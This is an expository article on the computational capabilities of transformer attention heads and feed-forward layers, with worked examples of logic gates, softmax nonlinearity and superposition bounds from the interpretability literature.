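# What transformer feed-forward layers and attention heads can and cannot compute

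## The two components and the claim about them

A transformer is a neural network with what Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 blocks. Each block contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, a final linear map turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

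Lecture courses and textbooks often add that attention gathers information and that only the feed-forward layer can combine it into a rule such as "if A and B, then C". This claim matters in practice to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained model reaches its outputs, because they can use it to decide where in the network to look for logic. It is also a mathematical claim, so it could be proved or refuted by a counterexample.

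### One sentence through one block

*Self-Attention and Transformers* (Hashimoto, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, uses the example sentence "Zuko made his uncle tea". We treat each word as one token and follow the third, "his".

The model begins with a stored vector for the word "his" and, in many designs, adds a vector for position 3. The sum, $x_3$, has $d$ entries; in GPT-3, $d$ is 12,288. The residual stream at position 3 starts as $x_3$. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is $x_3$ plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

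An attention head multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The results are the query, the key and the value, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 entries. Training sets the numbers in the matrices, which then stay the same for every text.

To update "his", the head takes the dot product of the query $q_3$ with the keys $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. A model that predicts text from left to right masks out later positions, so "uncle" and "tea" are excluded. Suppose the scores are 3 for "Zuko", 0 for "made" and 1 for "his". Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives 20.09, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 23.80. The resulting weights, 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114, are the head's attention pattern for this position. The weights in an attention pattern are always positive and sum to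 one.

The head adds up the three value vectors in those proportions, so the result is mostly the value of "Zuko". A fourth matrix, $W_O$, the output projection, maps this short vector back to $d$ entries. In one formula:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}$$

Here $i$ is the position that receives the update, $j$ and $l$ run over the positions up to and including $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $m$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The division by $\sqrt{m}$ is there for the sake of training. Without it, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, dot products grow with the length of the vectors and push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. (The scores 3, 0 and 1 above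 are the scores after this division.)

Once the heads have added their outputs, the residual stream at "his" holds something about Zuko as well as the pronoun. Call the new vector $y_i$. The feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FF}(y_i) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

and adds the result to $y_i$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the $d$ entries to a longer list, four times as long in GPT-3, so just under 50,000 numbers. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that training sets, known as biases. The function $\sigma$, the activation, acts on each number in the long list separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone; many models use GELU, a smoother function of much the same shape. Each hidden unit, whose activity is one number after $\sigma$, is a neuron. The matrix $W_2$ maps the neurons' values back to $d$ entries.

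A feed-forward layer applies the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ at every position, and no information passes between positions in this step. Feed-forward layers also hold most of a large model's weights. In *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) count about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in its feed-forward layers.

Both formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales the vector on its way into a layer. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out, arguing that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling factor. That factor depends on the input, so layer normalization is not strictly linear.

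### How heads add up, and how a head splits in two

An attention layer contains many heads. The original description of the transformer stacks their results end to end and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which makes it look as though the heads might interact there. They do not. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head and multiply out:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

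where $r^1$ is the weighted sum of values from head 1, and so on. Each head therefore works independently of the others in its layer, and the layer adds their outputs to the residual stream: with $H$ heads, $y_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_h(x)_i$. A head cannot respond to what another head in the same layer has just computed. If two heads' findings are to interact, something downstream of the addition has to do it.

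Within one head, two separate matrix products determine where information comes from and what information is moved. Ignoring scaling, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$, so the query and key matrices matter only through their product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. This product is the query-key circuit, which sets the attention weights. The value and output matrices matter only through $W_O W_V$, the value-output circuit, which determines what each position contributes in proportion to its weight. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits. In the example, the query-key circuit makes "his" give "Zuko" a weight of 0.844, and the value-output circuit determines whether the head copies the name, gender or grammatical number of "Zuko".

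This division limits what a single head can express. Elhage and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward layers, and examined how their heads handled word patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In a one-layer model, the query-key circuit can link "keep" to a current word "in" or "at", and the value-output circuit can link "keep" to a next word "mind" or "bay". But the head has no term linking "mind" to "in". A head that makes both correct phrases more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often saw errors of this type in their models.

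### Conditions as yes/no functions

Testing whether a component can "combine conditions" requires a precise definition of the phrase. It usually means computing a yes/no function of bits, where each bit is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. For two conditions A and B, the most important functions are AND, OR and exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two holds.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
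|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Parity extends XOR to any number of bits: it is true when the number of 1s is odd.

A linear threshold function is a yes/no function that is true exactly when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed threshold. AND is one, since $A + B > 1.5$ holds only in the last row of the table. OR is another, with the threshold lowered to 0.5. XOR is not one, because no choice of weights and threshold gives the right output in every row.

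A weighted sum with a threshold can compute AND but not XOR, as a drawing shows. The four rows are the corners of a square, with A running across and B running up. The weighted sum and threshold define a straight line through the square, and the output is "yes" on one side of it. For AND, the line only has to separate the top right corner from the other three. For XOR, the two "yes" corners are at opposite ends of one diagonal and the two "no" corners are at opposite ends of the other. If both "yes" corners are on one side of a line, so is the whole diagonal between them, including the centre of the square. The same is true of the "no" corners, so a line separating the two pairs would need the centre to be on both sides, which is impossible.

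The same result follows algebraically. Suppose weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a threshold $\tau$ gave XOR. The first row requires $0 \le \tau$, the middle rows require $w_A > \tau$ and $w_B > \tau$, and the last row requires $w_A + w_B \le \tau$. Adding the middle two inequalities gives $w_A + w_B > 2\tau \ge \tau$, which contradicts the last.

*The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course, describes XOR as the simplest yes/no function that a single-layer perceptron (an early network that computes one weighted sum and applies one threshold) cannot compute. It says this result helped cause a slump in neural network research from about 1969 to 1986. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter, shows that a network with one hidden layer can compute XOR and parity of any length. A transformer's feed-forward layer also has one hidden layer.

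Some rule must also turn the network's final vector into a yes or a no. Theorists mostly choose a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) use one in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*. Their model's input is $n$ bits, entered as tokens, followed by a fixed query token. One layer of heads processes this input, and the linear readout is applied to the resulting vector at the query token. The model represents a function if some choice of weights gives the right answer on all $2^n$ inputs.

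A linear readout applies its own threshold, so if A and B are in separate entries of the final vector, the readout can compute A AND B even if no earlier layer has combined them. It cannot compute XOR this way, so success on XOR is much stronger evidence about a component than success on AND.

A stricter requirement is that the component write a number into the residual stream for later layers to use, equal to 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. No linear function of the bits can do this, even with a constant added. Any such function $g$ satisfies $g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0)$, but the AND column of the table gives 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Writing the correct value is therefore a different task from reaching the correct decision, though people informally call both "combining conditions".

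### Represent, learn and use

A claim that a component can compute a function may mean that suitable weights exist (it can represent the function), that training finds such weights (it can learn the function), or that a particular trained model depends on them (it uses the function). *Neural Networks*, an online lesson on classifiers, distinguishes representing a solution from finding one with an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. In 1969, for example, networks with a hidden layer could represent XOR, but no widely known method existed for training them.

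Each question needs its own evidence. A proof can settle the question of representation. If it shows that no suitable weights exist, it also settles the other two questions, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. A proof that suitable weights exist leaves those two open, because the weights may require extreme precision or training may never reach them.

It is hardest to establish that a model uses a piece of information. Viswanathan and colleagues took up their question because of a one-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Parity could be read only weakly from the output of any single head, but almost perfectly from the heads' combined outputs. This finding is about a trained model, but it doesn't show that the model uses parity, because a researcher may be able to extract information from a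 vector even if no later layer depends on it.

Removing a component raises a similar difficulty. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) points out that studies which probe or edit feed-forward layers locate a function there without deleting the layer. Its own experiment trains models without these layers from the start. This measures what attention can learn without them, which may differ from what attention does in an ordinary model.

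### The argument that only feed-forward layers combine conditions

Hashimoto's slides give the common account. They list "No nonlinearities for deep learning! It's all just weighted averages" as a barrier to using self-attention, and the remedy is a feed-forward network after each attention layer. MIT's *Transformers*, a textbook chapter, compares the same division to older networks, with the weighted sum that mixes tokens corresponding to the linear layer and the transformation of each token corresponding to the nonlinear activation. In a familiar example from Sanderson and Sun, attention brings "Michael" and "Jordan" together at one position, and a neuron there works like an AND gate.

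Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors.
2. A weighted sum is a linear operation.
3. Combining conditions requires a nonlinear step.
4. Therefore only the feed-forward layers can combine conditions.

The first premise restates the formula for a head. The third holds when the model writes the value of an AND into the residual stream. If the model only has to make a decision that depends on the AND, the threshold in the readout may provide all the nonlinearity it needs.

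Only premise 2 is open to dispute. A weighted sum is linear in the things it sums when the weights are fixed, but a head computes its weights from the same input, through softmax. The MIT chapter stresses that attention weights depend on the data, and Hashimoto's slides say more precisely elsewhere that self-attention has no *elementwise* nonlinearities. That is correct, but it is a narrower claim than saying self-attention has no nonlinearities at all.

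Authors disagree about how much the dependence matters. *Multilayer Perceptron (MLP)*, a course page, says softmax adds some nonlinearity but calls it "not enough" for learning complex dependencies. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) treats attention as highly nonlinear in its own right because its weights depend on the data.

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) gives a more technical defence of the feed-forward layer. It accepts that attention is not linear over its whole range of inputs, but argues that attention behaves like a linear map to first order near any given input, and that the feed-forward layer supplies curvature which attention lacks. The first-order point gives this defence little support, because every smooth function is linear to first order, including a feed-forward layer with GELU. This objection does not affect the paper's milder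 claim that attention produces nonlinear effects less *efficiently*. That claim makes the dispute a quantitative one about which functions the softmax weights let attention compute and how many heads each function requires.

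## How a feed-forward layer combines conditions

A feed-forward layer can combine conditions, and any comparison with attention heads depends on how many neurons each combination takes. Suppose the layer uses ReLU, and the residual stream at one position contains bits $a$ and $b$, which indicate whether conditions A and B hold there. The bits are stored in separate directions, so a linear map can extract either one.

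### Gates made of neurons

A single neuron computes AND:

$$\text{AND}(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The sum inside the brackets is −1 when neither condition holds, 0 when one holds and 1 when both do. ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the neuron outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, which no linear function of the bits can do. If the neuron's column in $W_2$ is the direction for C, the layer adds C to the stream exactly when A and B both hold. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from this gate.

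XOR takes two neurons:

| $a$ | $b$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Since $a + b$ is never negative, $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ is simply $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ are still in the residual stream, a later layer can add them up for itself, and the only neuron XOR really needs is the AND neuron. The pattern extends to parity. With $s$ for the number of 1s among $n$ bits, the alternating sum

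$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots$$

gives parity with $n$ neurons. For three bits it equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as $s$ runs from 0 to 3.

A choice between two numbers, "if $c$ then $v$ else $w$", also takes two neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(v + M(c-1)) + \text{ReLU}(w - Mc)$$

Here $c$ is a bit, and $v$ and $w$ lie between 0 and a constant $M$. With $v = 3$, $w = 5$ and $M = 10$, the formula gives $\text{ReLU}(3) + \text{ReLU}(-5) = 3$ when $c = 1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-7) + \text{ReLU}(5) = 5$ when $c = 0$. Subtracting $M$ brings the unwanted number to zero or below, so ReLU outputs zero for it. If $v$ were 12, which is larger than $M$, the first term would be 2 at $c = 0$ and the result would be 7 instead of 5. Negative numbers need extra neurons because ReLU would set them to zero. For any $v$ between $-M$ and $M$, the difference $\text{ReLU}(v + M(c-1)) - \text{ReLU}(-v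 + M(c-1))$ equals $v$ when $c = 1$ and 0 when $c = 0$. To choose between two vectors, the layer repeats this computation for every entry.

In a trained network the inputs are rarely exact bits. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2 where it should be 0, the AND neuron outputs 0.2. Two neurons can round the sum $s = a + b$ instead:

$$\text{ReLU}(2s - 2.5) - \text{ReLU}(2s - 3.5)$$

This expression is 0 when $s$ is at most 1.25 and 1 when $s$ is at least 1.75, so the output is exact as long as the combined error in $a$ and $b$ is at most 0.25.

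### Logic with attention switched off

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) uses gates of this kind to turn logical formulas about a text into transformers. The formulas can express statements such as "the text contains twice as many 1s as 0s". The transformer first computes whether each elementary part of the formula is true at each position, and stores the result as 0 or 1 in one entry of that position's vector.

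For each "not", "and" or "or" in these parts, Chiang and colleagues add one more transformer layer and set the value matrix of its attention to zero. Every head then outputs the zero vector, whatever its attention pattern, and the stream reaches the feed-forward layer unchanged. The feed-forward layer computes $1 - a$ for "not", the minimum of $a$ and $b$ for "and", and their maximum for "or". A minimum takes one neuron, because

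$$\min(a, b) = b - \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

and the residual stream already holds $b$. For "not", the layer has to replace the old value, although a layer can only add to the stream. The solution is to add $-x$ along with the new value, using two neurons per entry, since $\text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x) = -x$.

The minimum has an advantage over $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ later in the construction, where attention counts the positions at which a part of the formula is true. Attention gives every position equal weight, so in a text of 99 tokens and a start marker, it outputs a count of 3 as 0.03. For numbers this small, Chiang and colleagues represent truth as any positive number and falsehood as any negative number, instead of as 1 and 0. The minimum of two numbers is positive exactly when both are, however small, whereas $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ would output 0 for 0.03 and 0.03.

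Layer normalization could disrupt this by rescaling the vector. In the part of the construction that handles 0s and 1s, Chiang and colleagues prevent this by storing each truth value as a pair, (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false. The vector's mean and variance are then the same for true and false, so suitable layer normalization settings can cancel the rescaling.

Chiang and colleagues' construction follows the common division of labour exactly, with attention gathering information and the feed-forward layers doing the logic. It proves that this division is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because they chose to switch attention off in the layers that handle the logic.

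### Layers that multiply

Many recent language models use a gated feed-forward layer, which has two input matrices in place of one and multiplies their results entry by entry:

$$\text{FF}(y) = W_2\,\big(\sigma(W_1 y) \odot (V y)\big)$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A bilinear layer has no $\sigma$. In SwiGLU, the common version, $\sigma$ is the Swish function $z / (1 + e^{-z})$, which is similar to ReLU but smooth.

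Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the entries of $y$. If one sum extracts $a$ and the other extracts $b$, their product $ab$ is AND. If both extract $a - b$, their product $(a-b)^2$ is XOR. One unit can also select between $v$ and $w$ by adding $c\,(v - w)$ to a $w$ that is already in the stream. With $v = 3$ and $w = 5$, the result is $5 - 2 = 3$ for $c = 1$ and 5 for $c = 0$. No constant $M$ limits the size of the numbers here. SwiGLU computes AND in almost the same way. Swish is 0 at 0 and about 0.731 at 1, so a unit that multiplies $\text{Swish}(a)$ by $b$ outputs 0.731 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An output weight of 1.368 scales the 0.731 to 1.

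The output of a bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree two in the input, however many units the layer has. The value of a three-way AND is $abc$, which has degree three, and no quadratic polynomial matches it on all eight rows of the truth table. A single bilinear layer therefore cannot write this value into the stream, while one ReLU neuron can, as $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$. Two bilinear layers in succession can also do it, by computing $ab$ and then multiplying by $c$.

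### Universal approximation and its price

With enough neurons, a ReLU layer can compute any yes/no function of $n$ bits. It can use one neuron for each row of the truth table on which the function is true. For the row $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, for example, the neuron is $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - 1)$, which is 1 on that row and 0 on the other seven. The sum of these neurons' outputs is the value of the function.

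A similar result, the universal approximation theorem, holds for continuous functions. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of input vectors, and any tolerance above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer and finitely many neurons whose output stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set, provided that the activation is not a polynomial. ReLU and GELU both qualify. Theorists use this result. For example, Chiang and colleagues mention that RASP, a programming language for describing transformers, lets feed-forward layers compute arbitrary functions because ReLU networks can approximate them.

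However, the theorem does not specify the width, meaning the number of neurons. For a function of $n$ conditions that is true on half of its truth-table rows, the truth-table method takes $2^{n-1}$ neurons. With 20 conditions that is 524,288 neurons, more than ten times the width of a GPT-3 layer. Often fewer neurons are enough. For example, parity is true on half of its rows but can be computed with $n$ neurons.

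Most functions have no such shortcut, which can be shown by counting. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use the general argument that an architecture able to compute every function in a family must have enough bits in its weights to tell the functions apart. There are $2^{2^n}$ yes/no functions of $n$ bits, so this takes $2^n$ bits, or about 34 billion for 35 conditions. One feed-forward layer of GPT-3 has about 1.2 billion weights, which hold about 19 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Almost every function of 35 conditions is therefore impossible for such a layer to compute, whatever its weights.

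Nor does the theorem have any bearing on whether training finds the weights.

### Many conjunctions in few neurons

A feed-forward layer cannot have a separate neuron for every possible AND of two features (properties of the input that a network represents), because there are too many pairs. Adler and Shavit cite work that found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and suggested the full number might be orders of magnitude higher. Even one million features form about 500 billion pairs.

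Networks can store more features than their vectors have entries, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap a little, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others, called interference. Superposition works if only a few features are active at a time. Computation in superposition means that neurons also share the work of computing new features.

Hänni and colleagues show how this can work for ANDs. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active when at least two of its features are active. A linear readout for A AND B averages the neurons connected to both A and B. Suppose there are 100 of these neurons, and five are also connected to a feature F.

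| Active features | Output of the 95 neurons without F | Output of the 5 neurons with F | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, F | 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| A, F | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

They measure this noise by $\varepsilon$, the furthest any readout may be from the correct 0 or 1 when no more than a fixed number of features are active. They prove that for a large number $m$ of features, a layer with on the order of $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ neurons can make all pairwise ANDs readable at once. If the features arrive in superposition, as expected in a residual stream, the width grows roughly as $\sqrt{m} / \varepsilon^2$, times logarithmic factors.

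These formulas describe growth and are poor guides to actual sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that $\log^8 m$, with logarithms to base 2, is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no other constant factor, the formula then gives $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. At ten million features, sharing neurons between pairs requires fewer neurons than using one per pair.

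Noise also builds up when one layer of logic feeds the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert correction layers, which move the values back toward 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width $d$ with these layers can imitate a logical circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ gates in each layer, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this deep version is only a proof sketch.

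Adler and Shavit study a different task, in which a network must compute a specified list of $m'$ ANDs with both inputs and outputs in superposition, and its answers must be exact after rounding. They assign each AND a random group of neurons and send both of its inputs there, so that every neuron in the group computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ plus some interference from overlapping groups. Further layers average the group and round the noise away. (Inputs that appear in many of the ANDs need different wiring.) The network has a constant number of layers, each with about $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons. This construction assumes that at most two input features are active. For $v$ active features, the width grows by a factor of about $v\,2^v \log m$. With ten active features, $v\,2^v$ alone is 10,240.

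They also prove that no network can do much better. Specifying an ordered list of $m'$ ANDs takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, and the weights must encode those bits. A layer that maps $n$ neurons to $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, so if the number of layers and bits per weight are fixed, $n$ must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. This means $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2 / \log n$ listed ANDs, or about 7.5 million for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants. The bound holds for every activation function, even if the network is allowed to be wrong on some inputs.

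Shi and colleagues explain why Hänni and colleagues' first result does not contradict this bound, even though it computes all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs with far fewer neurons, $\log^8 m$. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to record which pairs are on the list. The two constructions also differ for deep circuits, where one has about $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer and the other has nearly $d^2$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to the rounding after every stage, though Shi and colleagues caution that exact readout alone cannot explain the gap, because the tasks and the inputs covered also differ.

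The size of the stored vector is also a constraint. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give every AND its own threshold unit and calculate how many entries the vector needs when $k$ out of $m$ features are active and the features have random directions. When $k$ is very small compared with $m$, the vector needs between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$ entries (natural log). The factor is 2 if each unit has the best threshold and all outputs only need to be right with high probability. It is 16 if the threshold is fixed at 1.5 and the expected number of errors must approach zero. For 100 active features out of a million, their fuller formulas give roughly 21,000 to 29,000 entries, about twice the 12,288 in GPT-3's residual stream. If an adversary chooses which features are active, the requirement rises to the order of $k^2 \log m$.

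The two standards of error can give very different results. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$, because an extremely rare trial would produce a vast number of them.

These results all concern what weights could do. Whether training finds such weights seems to depend on the loss function. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When trained to minimize the squared error, the network learned half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that in this second network each feature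 used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features, much as in the theoretical constructions, although the outputs were on average about a fifth too small.

That task involved no ANDs, but Adler and Shavit point to later work in which small networks, trained in the usual way, learned to send both inputs of an AND to the same group of neurons. Larger models may compute ANDs differently. The theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) observes, but a trained layer's weights need not be sparse.

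Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer makes every pairwise AND readable to within $\varepsilon$ even when its weights are random. Extracting an AND from a trained layer's neurons therefore doesn't show that training produced it.

### One position at a time

All these gates need their conditions to be in the same vector, because a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. If two texts produce the same vector at some position, the layer's output there is the same for both, and widening the layer or adding more feed-forward layers cannot change this.

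In "Zuko made his uncle tea" and "Katara made his uncle tea", the vector at "his" is identical before any attention takes place, because it encodes only the word and its position. No feed-forward layer can compute "the subject is Zuko and this word is *his*" there until an attention head has brought information about the name to that position.

The information then arrives multiplied by the attention weight. In the earlier example, the head at "his" gave "Zuko" a weight of 0.844, so a bit of 1 at "Zuko" arrives as 0.844 and the AND neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(0.844 + 1 - 1) = 0.844$. If the same head spread its attention over a longer text and gave "Zuko" only 0.2, the neuron would output 0.2, and the rounding gate would output 0 even though both conditions hold. A gate's weights and bias therefore have to suit the attention weights that scale its inputs, and these attention weights change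 from one text to the next.

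## What is linear in attention and what softmax changes

The second premise of the common argument, that an attention head performs a linear operation, holds only while the attention weights stay fixed.

### What holds for fixed weights

If the attention weights are constants, a head's output is a fixed weighted sum of the vectors $W_O W_V x_j$, so it is linear in the input vectors. A layer adds its heads' outputs, so it is linear too. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* gives this result for a layer whose inputs have already been normalized. Elhage and colleagues use the same fact to analyse models. They imagine running an attention-only model twice on the same text, recording the attention patterns in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. Without layer normalization, the next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

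The study of attention-only models also proves that a head's output, before $W_O$ maps it back to the residual stream, always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, even when the attention weights vary. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, with weights that are at least zero and sum to one. The output stays in this set because attention weights are positive and sum to one. If there are only two tokens, with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the convex hull is the line segment between them, so the head can output (0.5, 0.5) but never (1, 1). Two heads can reach (1, 1) together, because the layer adds their outputs.

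The convex hull can be a constraint in practice. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) studies networks that use attention to combine a sample's elements and predict a number. When the elements are similar, softmax weights them almost equally, and the combined vector stays close to their mean. The paper's remedy is to sharpen the weights and then amplify the vector's deviation from the mean, which can move the vector outside the hull.

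With a single token in the context, there is nothing to choose between. Softmax divides $e^s$ by itself, so the weight is 1 whatever the score $s$. In an attention-only model without normalization, the whole network is then one linear map, however many layers it has. With normalization, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = \left(I + \frac{B_\ell}{\rho_\ell}\right) x_\ell$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $B_\ell$ is a constant matrix built from the layer's value and output matrices, and $\rho_\ell$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x_\ell$. The input can bend the map only through the numbers $\rho_\ell$, one per layer. The main attention-only model in the study has 20 layers and therefore 20 such numbers, while each feed-forward layer in the standard models it is compared with has 2,048 neurons. Every left-to-right model is in this situation at the first position of every text.

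### Three nonlinear steps

Holding the attention patterns fixed gives a linear map for one text, but another text produces different patterns and therefore a different map. Fixing which neurons are active makes a feed-forward layer with ReLU look linear too, because each active neuron then passes on its weighted sum and each inactive one outputs zero. Linearity under a fixed pattern therefore does not distinguish attention from feed-forward layers.

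A small calculation shows that a head is nonlinear. Let every vector have one entry, let the head's four matrices each be the number 1, and let the inputs be $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. At position 2 the scores are 0 and 1, the weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and the output is 0.731. If we double the inputs, the scores become 0 and 4 and the output becomes $0.982 \times 2 = 1.96$. If the head were linear, the output would only double, to 1.46.

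Part of this nonlinearity comes from the query-key product. The score $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$ multiplies features of the reading position $i$ by features of the position $j$ it reads from. It is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If the query extracts a bit $a$ from $x_i$ and the key extracts a bit $b$ from $x_j$, the score is $ab$, which is the AND of a condition at position $i$ and a condition at position $j$. A bilinear feed-forward layer can only multiply features that are already in the same vector.

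If we ignore position, a head's query-key scores in a one-layer model form a table with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible earlier token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. A head with 64-dimensional queries cannot set them all independently, because the table has rank at most 64.

The exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Since $e^{s+t} = e^s e^t$, adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to every other token by about 148, whatever the score was before. When several pieces of evidence each add to the score, their effects on the token's relative weight therefore multiply.

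In softmax attention, a high score for one token reduces the influence of the rest only when the head divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, describe a head with a given query as a pair of running totals. A token with score $s_j$ and value $v_j$ adds $e^{s_j} v_j$ to the numerator and $e^{s_j}$ to the denominator, and the head divides the first total by the second at the end. Until that division, no earlier token affects what another contributes.

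Even without softmax's exponential and division, a head would not be linear in its input, because it would output $\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$, where every term multiplies three quantities computed from the input.

### A head that copies only if A and B

Let $a$ be 1 if condition A holds at the reading position and $b$ be 1 if condition B holds at an earlier position, with each 0 otherwise. Suppose the query and key matrices make the score between the two positions $10ab$. A reference token, such as a start token, scores 5 for every query and has a value vector of zero. For now, suppose the head can attend only to the reference token and the token at the earlier position.

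| $a$ | $b$ | Score of the earlier position | Its weight | Weight of the reference token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

In the last row the weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + e^5) = 1/(1 + e^{-5})$, and in the others it is $1/(1 + e^5)$. So without a feed-forward layer, the head copies almost the whole value from the earlier position if A holds at the current position and B holds at the earlier one, and almost nothing otherwise.

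This also means that a head's output can encode a fact that no single token carried, even though the output stays within the convex hull of the values. If the earlier position has the value 1 and the reference token has the value 0, the hull is the interval from 0 to 1, and the output's place in that interval encodes whether A and B both hold. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* concludes from the convex-hull property that an attention layer "selects and transports content present in context" and cannot create representations that the context does not support. That is correct only about which vectors a head can reach.

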